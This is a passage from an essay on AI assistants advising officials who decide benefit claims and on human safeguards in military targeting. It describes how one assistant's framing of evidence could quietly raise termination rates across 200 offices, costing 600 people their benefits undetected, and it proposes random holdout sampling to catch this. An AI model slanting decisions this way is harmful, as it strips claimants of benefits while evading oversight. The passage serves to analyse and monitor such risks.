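One reason is that fewer officials take part. If 40 officials used to decide these claims, a minister who wanted to cut people off unlawfully needed most of them to cooperate, and any of them could refuse or call a journalist. Now the minister needs only one official to cooperate. The same worry applies to the military. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026) presents a human in the "kill chain", the sequence of decisions before a lethal strike, as a partial answer to a threat to democracy. But one person in the chain is a much smaller safeguard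 than the many people whose cooperation armies have traditionally needed.

Another reason is that the same assistant may advise everyone. Suppose 200 offices use it, each with 60 hard claims, and officials working alone would end half of them. The way the assistant sets out the evidence raises the share to 55%. Each office ends 33 hard claims instead of 30, which nobody would notice. Each decision is one that a reasonable official could have made, but across the 200 offices, 600 more people lose their benefit. A seeded-error test would not detect this, because there may be no errors in any of the 600 files.

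The agencies could detect the shift by having officials decide a random 5% of the hard claims without the assistant. In one office that is three claims, which is too few to show anything. Across all 200 offices it is 600, enough to compare the two termination rates with a margin of error of about four percentage points, so a five-point difference would probably show up. The people who make the rules would still have to decide whether the officials or the assistant had read them correctly.
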